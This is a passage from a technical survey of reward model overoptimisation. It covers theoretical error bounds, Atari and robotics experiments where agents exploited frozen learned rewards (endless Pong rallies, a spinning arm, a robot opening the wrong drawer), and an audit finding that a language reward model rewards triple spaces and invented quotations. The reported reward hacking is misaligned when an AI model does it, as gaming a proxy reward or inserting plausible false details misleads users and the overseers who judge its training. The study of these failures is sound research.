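A policy's regret is the true reward of the best available policy minus its own. Always giving the good recipe would earn 1, so the regret at $\beta=0.5$ is 1.53, compared with 0.52 before training. A reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to a policy with high regret, a mismatch that Fluri and colleagues study in their 2024 paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

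Reducing the average error helps less than one might expect. The artifact becomes as common as the good reply when

$$\beta=\frac{r(\text{artifact})-r(\text{good})}{\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{good})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{artifact})\big)}$$

which here is $2/\log 50$, or 0.51. If the artifact were one reply in a million, the mean error would be 0.000005 and the threshold would still be 0.15. Making the artifact ten thousand times rarer cuts the average error by the same factor but divides the threshold by only 3.4, because rarity counts through its logarithm. In practice a very rare artifact is safer than this suggests, since a policy learns from replies that it has sampled and may never happen to write that one.

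Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, has the same weakness because it averages over whichever pairs the test contains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward models' accuracy and the performance of the policies trained on them, and models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even if a reward model ranks every reply correctly, training on it can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly when it gives the policy's replies nearly equal scores. A less accurate model with wider gaps can do better for a while. Slow improvement is much less worrying than learning the artifact, but it is another reason not to judge a policy by its reward model's accuracy.

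### Bounds that depend on coverage

The missing quantity is how far the policy has moved towards replies that were rare in the reward model's training data. Tang and colleagues measure it with the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average, over the training data, of the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. Squaring makes it much more sensitive than KL to a rare reply that has become common. Their bound on the gap between expected proxy reward and expected true reward is

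$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\,\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{mean squared error in training}}$$

The proof writes the policy's average error as a weighted average over the training data and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the three-reply example the mean squared error is 0.25, so its root is 0.5. At $\beta=0.5$ the coverage factor is 4.95 and the bound is 2.48. The actual gap, between 1.92 and −0.53, is 2.45. (The paper scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but this step works on any scale.)

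The full theorem compares a policy's score in a finite evaluation with its true objective, and adds two more terms. The first is sampling error, the only term that a larger evaluation with the same reward model reduces. With 10,000 questions, one reply to each, $\beta=0.1$ and log probability ratios clipped at 5, it is at most about 0.06 with 95 per cent confidence. The second comes from clipping those ratios, which engineers do for stability but which slightly changes the objective.

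Two assumptions limit how the bound applies to new inputs. The training error is measured against the true reward, which comparisons between replies do not reveal directly. The $\chi^2$ divergence must also be finite, so any question users might ask, paired with any reply the policy might give, must have had some chance of appearing in the training data. If questions about preserving food make up 0.1 per cent of the labelled questions and 5 per cent of users' questions, the factor for prompts is a manageable 1.84. If they make up none of the labelled questions, the factor is infinite and the theorem cannot rule out failure, though the policy may still do well.

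Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bound the true reward from below instead. They build on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, who count it as reward hacking when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, yet optimising it leaves the true reward lower than where it started. By that definition the policy at $\beta=1$ is hacking and the one at $\beta=2$ is not. With $\rho$ as the correlation and $\Delta$ as the rise in proxy reward, the guarantee is

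$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\rho\,\Delta-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta^2}$$

where the rewards are in units of their standard deviations under the reference policy. The first term is the gain that the correlation promises. The second is the most that the uncorrelated part of the true reward could take away.

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.60. In ordinary units, the guarantee is a gain of 0.061 at $\beta=2$ and a loss of 0.013 at $\beta=1$. The actual results match these figures exactly because, with only three replies, the example is the worst case that the correlation allows. Liu and colleagues train policies against this kind of worst case. In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that penalises only drift.

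The correlation $\rho$ is hard to know because measuring it requires true rewards, and a value measured on one set of inputs may not hold on another. On the preserving questions it is −0.43. Liu and colleagues also note that $\rho$ does not limit how bad the true reward could be for behavior the reference policy never produces.

### A penalty that grows faster than KL

If $\chi^2$ measures the danger better than KL does, engineers could penalise it directly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. When rewards span a range $R_{\max}$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a reply more probable by a factor of up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Adding a $\chi^2$ penalty lowers the limit to roughly $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. With $R_{\max}=3$ and $\beta=0.5$, the limit falls from about 403 to about 7.

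In the three-reply example, a pure $\chi^2$ penalty gives a true reward of 0.83 at the best penalty strength, compared with 0.54 for the best KL penalty. The policy stops writing plain recipes and writes the artifact 6 per cent of the time. But if the same probability factors carry over to the preserving questions, the true reward there falls from 0.25 to −0.20. This is because the penalty limits drift on the questions used in training and doesn't account for questions on which the artifact was already common.

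Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a variant of direct preference optimisation and prove a guarantee for it. They define a policy's coverage coefficient as how many times more likely the policy is to give a reply than the reference policy is, averaged over the policy's own replies. A policy that always gives the good recipe has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives the artifact has a coefficient of 100. Guarantees for ordinary methods typically depend on the highest coefficient of any policy that training could produce. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy grows with that policy's own coefficient, so training can still match a good policy that the data cover well, even if they cover bad policies poorly.

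The guarantee assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the network can represent the ideal penalised policy. Both assumptions are common in this literature, but neither is exactly true. The constant is a bigger practical problem because it includes $e^{2R_{\max}}$, again about 403 for a range of 3. The theorem therefore shows how the shortfall shrinks with more data but gives little indication of its actual size. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which may be circular.

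*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that reinforcement learning with an ordinary KL penalty can also have a guarantee under partial coverage, provided the learned reward has a finite limit. This assumption is realistic for a neural network scoring text of limited length, but less natural for direct preference optimisation, whose implicit reward is a logarithm of a probability ratio with no obvious ceiling. A finite limit alone is weak protection, since the policy in the three-reply example fails even though no score exceeds 3.

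### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues' argument that independent noise cannot reduce quality applies to normal noise and noise within tight limits. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

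The proof constructs such a policy. It leaves most replies alone and raises the probability of a score above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Those replies add at least about $c$ to the average, since each scores more than $t$. If $q$ is the original probability of such a score, the divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,q}$$

Suppose a reply's reward error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Changing the policy so that 1 per cent of replies have an error above 1,000 adds at least 10 points to the average error, with a KL divergence from the original policy of 0.15 nats. Giving one reply in 100,000 an error above a million also adds at least 10 points, but with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

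In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the replies stay the same, so true quality hardly changes while the proxy reward grows without limit. A KL penalty cannot prevent this, because the policy has barely drifted. The result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence, and that the danger is greater when engineers hold the divergence at a target value.

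The researchers also tested whether the scores of real reward models look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. The scores cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because a model that reads text of limited length has finitely many inputs and therefore a maximum score. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

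Heavy tails therefore seem an unlikely explanation for failures of language reward models like these, although a stronger search might find higher scores. They are a more plausible explanation where the reward is a quantity such as financial profit. Clipping the reward removes the tail, but it would also give a trading system the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Errors that depend on quality

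If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality. With a proxy reward of $V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error, the tilt splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. The first factor shifts probability towards better replies, while the second has the same average effect on good and bad replies because the error is independent of quality. Since Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors in those experiments probably depended on quality.

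The error can depend on quality without being biased. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for replies of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with a variance of 4. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling replies that happened to get a large upward error, because replies good enough to earn those scores are far rarer. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected replies cannot settle above 1.

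Gans models the dependence by splitting the proxy reward in two:

$$r=\alpha\,q+(1-\alpha)\,s$$

Here $q$ is the probability that a reply is acceptable, $s$ is a spurious feature and $\alpha$ is the weight on real quality. Training reweights replies of quality $q$ in proportion to $e^{\alpha q/\beta}$ times the average of $e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}$ among those replies. If the spurious feature is equally common at every level of quality, the second factor is constant and the error only makes training less efficient, as a larger penalty $\beta$ would. If the feature is more common among bad replies, the second factor favors them, and it can outweigh the first as $\beta$ falls.

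In Gans's numerical example, a "hack" makes up 2 per cent of the original replies. Its acceptability is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the best reply, but the reward model scores it 0.64 and the best reply 0.62. Under the formula, as the penalty weight $\beta$ decreases, average acceptability rises from 0.743 to about 0.86 and then falls. It drops below its starting value once $\beta$ is under about 0.008, and approaches 0.4 as $\beta$ approaches zero. Because the hack's lead in score is so small, it takes over only when the penalty is very weak, so a fault like this could go unnoticed through many ordinary training runs.

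Splitting the reward this way assumes very little, since we can choose $s$ to account for any error in the reward model. The main assumption is about how $s$ relates to quality, and that relation can change between training and use. For example, padding may accompany careful weekday recipes but careless advice on preserving food. Gans proves that the tilt can never lower the average when the reward matches acceptability exactly and the objective stays fixed. This result is useful mainly for showing that optimisation does no harm by itself.

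### When good generalisation is provable

All the failures so far start with a wrong reward. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead study how well a policy trained on true rewards does on new prompts. They prove a bound on its shortfall from the best policy that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts roughly halve the bound.

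The proof depends on feature coverage. The model describes each prompt and reply by a list of numbers, its features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Training can learn a weight only if its feature varies among the replies to some training prompt. Li and colleagues assume that the part of a new reply's features that lies outside the combinations seen in training shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Changing one training prompt then has little effect on how the policy performs, and a policy that depends so little on any single example cannot have overfitted much. The researchers also show that if the prompts cover every direction in the feature space, training recovers the true weights exactly once there are enough prompts.

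Simulations with 24 and 32 features matched the predicted rate, but they were designed to satisfy the assumptions. In a language model, the reward is unlikely to be a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes the features as well. The paper also assumes that the possible replies to a prompt have linearly independent features, so there can be no more replies than features, but a language model can write vastly more replies than it has features. True rewards are available in some settings, such as mathematics problems with known answers, but not for most open-ended requests. The bounds also require an impractical number of steps to give the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. Full gradient ascent takes $n^2$ steps, while stochastic gradient ascent, which needs less computation per step, takes $n^4$. For 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ or $10^{16}$ steps.

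Coverage is the assumption that matters most for new inputs, and more data does not ensure it. Suppose one feature of a cooking reply records whether a safety warning comes early. If all the training questions are about weekday recipes, which need no warning, the feature has the same value in every reply the policy writes during training, and its weight cannot be learned even from a perfect reward. Another 100,000 weekday questions would not help, but a few hundred about preserving food might be enough to determine the weight.

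## Games and robots trained on a frozen learned reward

Many early experiments with learned rewards used video games and simulated robots because the true reward in these settings, unlike that for a piece of writing, can be observed directly, for example as a game's score or whether a robot arm reached its target. Researchers could hide the true reward from the policy, train it on a reward model alone, and then use the true reward to check how well it had done.

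### Atari agents

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers kept refitting the reward model with new clips as the agent improved. To test whether refitting mattered, they also ran a version that collected every comparison at the start of training. A program labelled those clips using the game's own score, so the labels contained no human error.

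The version with only early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, and played extremely long rallies repeating the same moves. According to the paper, the agent's play moved away from the early clips, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones, because a beginner at Pong often misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent.

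In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested on nine games whether a reward model does better when it is fitted to clips from a whole training run. Their agents first imitated an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that the researchers updated every 100,000 steps, using 6,800 comparisons in all. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

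The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the reward model's score rose steeply while the game score plummeted. Agents trained with continuing feedback had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

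The paper attributes the loopholes partly to the timing of rewards. The learned reward tracked the game score fairly well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps, the length of a clip. An agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For instance, if the reward model gives points when the character is about to reach a treasure, an agent could earn them repeatedly by approaching and backing away.

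With continuing feedback, labellers can give low ratings to behaviour that exploits the reward model as soon as it becomes common. The frozen model had been corrected for what the first agent tried, but a new agent trained from scratch could find other exploits. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback, although in runs with continuing feedback the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose.

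### How a reward model learns the wrong cause

An Atari reward model takes pixels as input, so it is hard to tell what it rewards. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) instead used tasks with a short list of known features. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that appears alongside the cause of an outcome in the data but does not produce the outcome.

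In their Reacher task, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward at each step is

$$R=-\lVert\text{fingertip}-\text{target}\rVert-\lVert\text{torque}\rVert^2$$

so the arm should get close without using much force. The reward model receives thirteen numbers. Five of them matter: three for the gap between fingertip and target, and two for the torques. The other eight are distractors, namely the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speeds of the joints.

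The researchers ran an expert policy with between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions replaced by random ones. They compared every pair among 324 such runs, using the true reward to label the 52,326 comparisons. The reward model trained on these labels ranked 96.6 per cent of new pairs correctly. The table compares a policy trained on this reward model with one trained on the true reward.

| Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
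|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |

The first policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Reinforcement learning had worked as intended, since this policy earned a far higher learned return than the successful one. The fault was in the reward model, which gave joint speed a small positive weight because speed and true reward were slightly correlated in its training data.

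A simplified example shows why a small weight on joint speed was enough. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance to the target plus 0.02 times the joint speed. If speeds in the training data never exceed 5, the speed term adds at most 0.1 and seldom changes which of two runs scores higher. But an arm spinning at a speed of 50 gets 1.0 from that term. If the fingertip can never be more than 0.4 from the target, reaching the target adds at most 0.4, which is less than the arm gets from spinning.

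More comparisons of the same kind did not help. When the number rose from 780 to 52,326, the reward model's accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Removing the distractors helped a great deal, and the policy got worse almost in proportion to the number that remained.

Removing distractors cannot help when the learned reward depends on a relevant feature in the wrong way. In a second task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs, so the signed distance between them predicted success about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

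Tien and colleagues also simulated labellers who make mistakes, mostly on close comparisons. In one set of experiments, fewer than 3 per cent of the labels were wrong and the reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. To find out why, the researchers used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. In the feeding task, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on clean labels (0.136 against 0.165) on the reward model's own training data, so an engineer using that data to choose between them would have picked the wrong one. The noisy-label model was further from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130) on the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning.

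Hiding a relevant feature from the reward model did even more damage. When the reward model's input left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4 per cent of the time. With the food included, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without any information about the food, so the robot could do the task without that information, but the reward model needed it to score the task correctly.

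The researchers estimated how far each policy had moved from the reward model's training data by training a classifier to distinguish the policy's behavior from that data. They used the classifier's outputs to calculate a KL divergence, summed over both directions. Hiding the food raised the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7. Noisy labels raised it in three of four settings, with the largest increase in the feeding task, from 4.7 to 13.2.

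Subtracting this estimate from the reward made the results worse, because the policy also exploited errors in the frozen classifier. Training a language model avoids classifier errors, because engineers can calculate the usual KL penalty directly from the two policies' probabilities.

In all these cases the reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had a correct reward but learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

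Better-chosen comparisons can reveal that a feature accompanies success without causing it. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. When the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success. The water also calms if the agent stops elsewhere, so a comparison that includes such a stop separates calm water from success.

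The method looks for the run whose ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters and inserts it into a full ranking of the earlier runs. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 with the same number of comparisons, mainly because fewer runs settled on the water as the goal. The evidence is modest because each method had only five runs, and every method did badly on one of the six tasks.

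### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Newer reward models for robots score camera images against a written instruction, so one model can serve many tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained robot policies against such models. They used the simulator's internal state, which the reward models had no access to, to record what the robots did. Their main reward model, Robometer, takes eight frames and outputs the probability that the robot has succeeded.

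One task was to open the middle drawer of three. Besides successes, the researchers counted wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one. They used diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of arm movements over several steps, and optimised them in two ways:

- In the main protocol, PPO changed all 251.7 million parameters of the network that removes the noise, over 5,040 practice attempts.
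- In the constrained protocol, the network stayed fixed and a small selector learned which of 24 noise sequences to give it. The choice is so limited that the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be applied almost directly.

The next table shows the main protocol's results, in percentage points, on 512 test attempts per policy. The policy initially succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent.

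| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

On a physical robot arm, success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent of trials after training with the Robometer reward model, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. Judged by the success rate alone, the training would have seemed to go well. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave a similar result.

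Testing Robometer beforehand in the usual way would not have revealed the problem either. A common test is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Robometer's was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone it was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A=\lambda\,A_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other failures}}$$

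Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, about 0.17 before training. The other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, were easy to recognise, and the formula implies an AUROC of about 0.91 for them. The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and would have risen only to 0.93 if it had scored them all below every success.

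The exponential tilt derived earlier explains why training amplified these failures. As the KL penalty begins to weaken, the share $p_c$ of each kind of outcome changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\log p_c}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

so an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. Both successes and wrong-object failures therefore grew at the expense of the low-scoring attempts. Robometer did not have to score the wrong drawer above the right one.

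The spinning arm had moved outside its reward model's training data, whereas the robot was already opening the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven before reinforcement learning began. Keeping the policy close to its starting point would only have slowed how fast this error grew. Because the error was present from the start, engineers can also look for it in advance by scoring a few hundred attempts by the initial policy and comparing the average scores.

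Luo and colleagues tried this on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. The initial policy picked a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target, and they compared the scores for those two outcomes. They predicted that training would make the policy stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check gave the correct prediction in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

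The constrained protocol tested the size of the changes as well as their direction. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In two drawer runs, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring noise sequences, wrong-object failures became dominant, and success fell, as in ordinary overoptimisation.

The researchers tested a fix, shown in the last row of the first results table for the drawer. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, and had Robometer score new images of the scene. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. This fix needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the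 other drawers too.

### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

A more general remedy is to keep the reward model up to date. Engineers sample the policy's latest outputs, ask people to compare them, refit the reward model and resume training the policy. An exploit has to become common before it raises the average reward much, and by then it is likely to appear in the samples, where labellers can reject it. Fresh data lower the coverage factor in the earlier error bound because the outputs that the policy now favours are no longer rare in the reward model's training data.

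Human labels for Atari were fairly cheap but slow to arrive. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. In the human-labelled runs by Ibarz and colleagues, new labels arrived about every six hours, and the agent took another 1.2 million steps in between.

With language models, repeated training is also burdensome because the reward models and policies are large. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that shorter intervals between rounds bring larger improvements but require training from scratch more often. Its alternative is to make small updates to the reward model and the policy as each batch of choices arrives.

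Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed a small language model through four rounds of retraining. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled replies to 1,000 instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the policy had moved far from that point. For most methods the gains became small after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Because the models were small and the labels came from a gold model, the gains may level off after a different number of rounds in a commercial system.

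Fitting each new reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but each round takes more compute than the last. With 1,000 new comparisons a round, the fourth reward model trains on 4,000, and the four together process 10,000, compared with 4,000 if each used only the latest batch. Methods that need less compute, such as averaging the reward models from different rounds, performed worse with the smaller proxies but came close with the larger ones.

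Restarting the policy from the original supervised model each round gave the most reliable results, although it discarded what the policy had learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, partly because long training had made their replies less varied.

Retraining the reward model does not always work, even when the labels are correct. Tien and colleagues retrained it 50 times, each time adding comparisons with ten runs of the latest policy. The reward model still had a low test error, but the policy still performed badly. They started retraining only after the policy had trained on a faulty reward, and they continued from that policy, so it may have been stuck like the policies that Wolf and colleagues could not rescue.

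Repeated rounds can also preserve errors that the judges share with the policy's training signal. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. Ibarz and colleagues had a simpler problem, which was that the people labelling the Atari clips had preferences that differed from the games' scoring. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. The labellers kept adding new labels throughout these runs, but with the same preferences.

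## The quirks of reward models for language

Researchers who train game-playing agents can check a learned reward against the game's own score. Most written replies have no such score, so researchers have to find a language reward model's quirks by working out which features of a text raise its reward. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated this search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) and audited Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, it and a sister version outperformed every other model evaluated on RewardBench 2, a widely used test of how well reward models rank replies. Its quirks therefore didn't prevent it from scoring well on a standard accuracy test.

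### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Two replies to the same question usually differ in many ways, so a gap between their scores doesn't show which difference caused it. The audit used counterfactual pairs instead. A language model rewrites a reply to add one attribute, such as a closing "Hope this helps!", and changes as little else as it can. The reward model's bias towards attribute $A$ is the average gap in score,

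$$B(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_0)\right]$$

where $y_A$ is the reply with the attribute and $y_0$ is the same reply without it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges the same pairs. Its preference for the attribute is a win rate, with ties counting half:

$$W(A)=P(\text{judge picks } y_A)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{tie})$$

The audit counts an attribute as a bias if $B(A)$ is above zero and $W(A)$ is below 0.5. "Hope this helps!" raised scores by about 0.9, but the judge had no preference, so the phrase didn't count as a bias.

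To find attributes worth testing, the researchers chose 20 topics, ranging from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, and had language models write user prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then suggested attributes that separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones, which gave about 64 candidates per topic. The search measured $B$ and $W$ for each candidate and kept those that best combined a high $B$ with a low $W$. A language model wrote four variations on each of these, and the cycle repeated. Over five rounds, the search tried about 320 candidates per topic.

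The search would probably have missed its strangest result if it had tested only its initial guesses. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, which led the search to propose "minor spelling errors" as an attribute. Spelling errors lowered the score by 0.40, and a variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91, which led the search to triple spaces.

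Seventeen candidate biases, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached a final test with unseen prompts. Three language models from different companies did the rewriting, and a bias had to be significant for at least two of them. Ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of these, with the range across the three rewriters. The last column gives the share of ordinary sampled replies that already had the attribute.

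| Attribute added | Topic | Change in score | Judge's win rate | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% | 0% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% | 1.6% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% | 10.2% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% | 6.0% |
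| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% | 33.1% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 in the reward model's scores implies a 77 per cent chance that a labeller would choose the triple-spaced version, but the judge chose it 2 per cent of the time.

The unsourced quotations turned out to be part of a broader fault. In one example, a user asked whether an *Elden Ring* update had secretly let players on different machines play together. The original reply said that it could not verify this. The rewriter added an invented statement from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes". Wang and colleagues then tested a more general attribute of their own, specific invented details that are false but not obviously so. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the replies containing them in only 15.6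 per cent of comparisons. The researchers speculate that reward models like this one may partly explain why language models become more convincing during RLHF without becoming more accurate.

### Preferences that appear only on some prompts

The same audit tested seven common formatting features on two sets of prompts. Putting a reply into list form changed its score by 0.02 on average on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, but raised it by 2.30 on 64 prompts asking for a guide to an everyday task. Only bold text clearly raised the score on the broad mixture.

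An average over prompts weights each kind of prompt by how common it is, so a strong preference on a small group can vanish. If how-to questions made up 5 per cent of a mixture, and lists raised the score by 2.30 on those questions but lowered it by 0.10 on everything else, the overall bias would be $0.05\times2.30-0.95\times0.10$, or 0.02.

Triple spaces are a starker example, because their effect on the score changes sign between topics. They raised the score by 2.37 when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed and by 1.09 on medical questions, but lowered it by 2.20 on Python debugging and by 3.68 on workplace emails. The average across all 20 topics, which had equal numbers of prompts, is only 0.07, so an engineer who looked at the average alone would conclude that spacing hardly affects the score.

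A reward model may well be right to prefer lists in how-to guides, since numbered steps are easy to follow. A policy could still learn to use lists there and then use them for questions where they don't help. In that case, the policy would have generalised badly from a reward that was correct in training. A preference for triple spaces, by contrast, is a fault in the reward itself, because no user asking about a politician wants them.

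### A language model as the standard

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have quirks of its own, so the audit could blame the reward model for a reasonable preference. For example, people might disagree with the judge about the mental health advice. One user asked for confirmation that aircraft trails were a cover for population control, and the original reply was "I can't help with that." The rewrite added a sentence suggesting professional help if the matter was causing distress. Some readers would find that patronising and others considerate.

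The choice of judge hardly matters for triple spaces and made-up quotations, because readers can see these faults for themselves. The researchers also checked the candidates by hand before the final test and kept only those that people would find undesirable.

Biases that the judge shares with the reward model are harder to deal with. If both overrate confident prose, $W$ comes out above 0.5 and the search discards the attribute. The audit therefore probably misses real biases more often than it reports false ones. It can also miss an attribute that is absent from the sampled answers, unless a later variation happens to reach it.

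The models that do the rewriting are another source of error. Long, wordy bullet points in TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 when one model did the rewriting and by 0.27 when another did. Most of the larger increase must have come from something else the first model changed, or from how it added the attribute. Requiring agreement between rewriters kept this attribute off the list of ten.

### Length and hedging

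Questions with known answers let researchers test a reward model without a judge. This is useful for length, the artifact they have studied most, which Singhal and colleagues examined in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that learned rewards correlate with length and that the resulting policies become verbose.

Length bias has since changed direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

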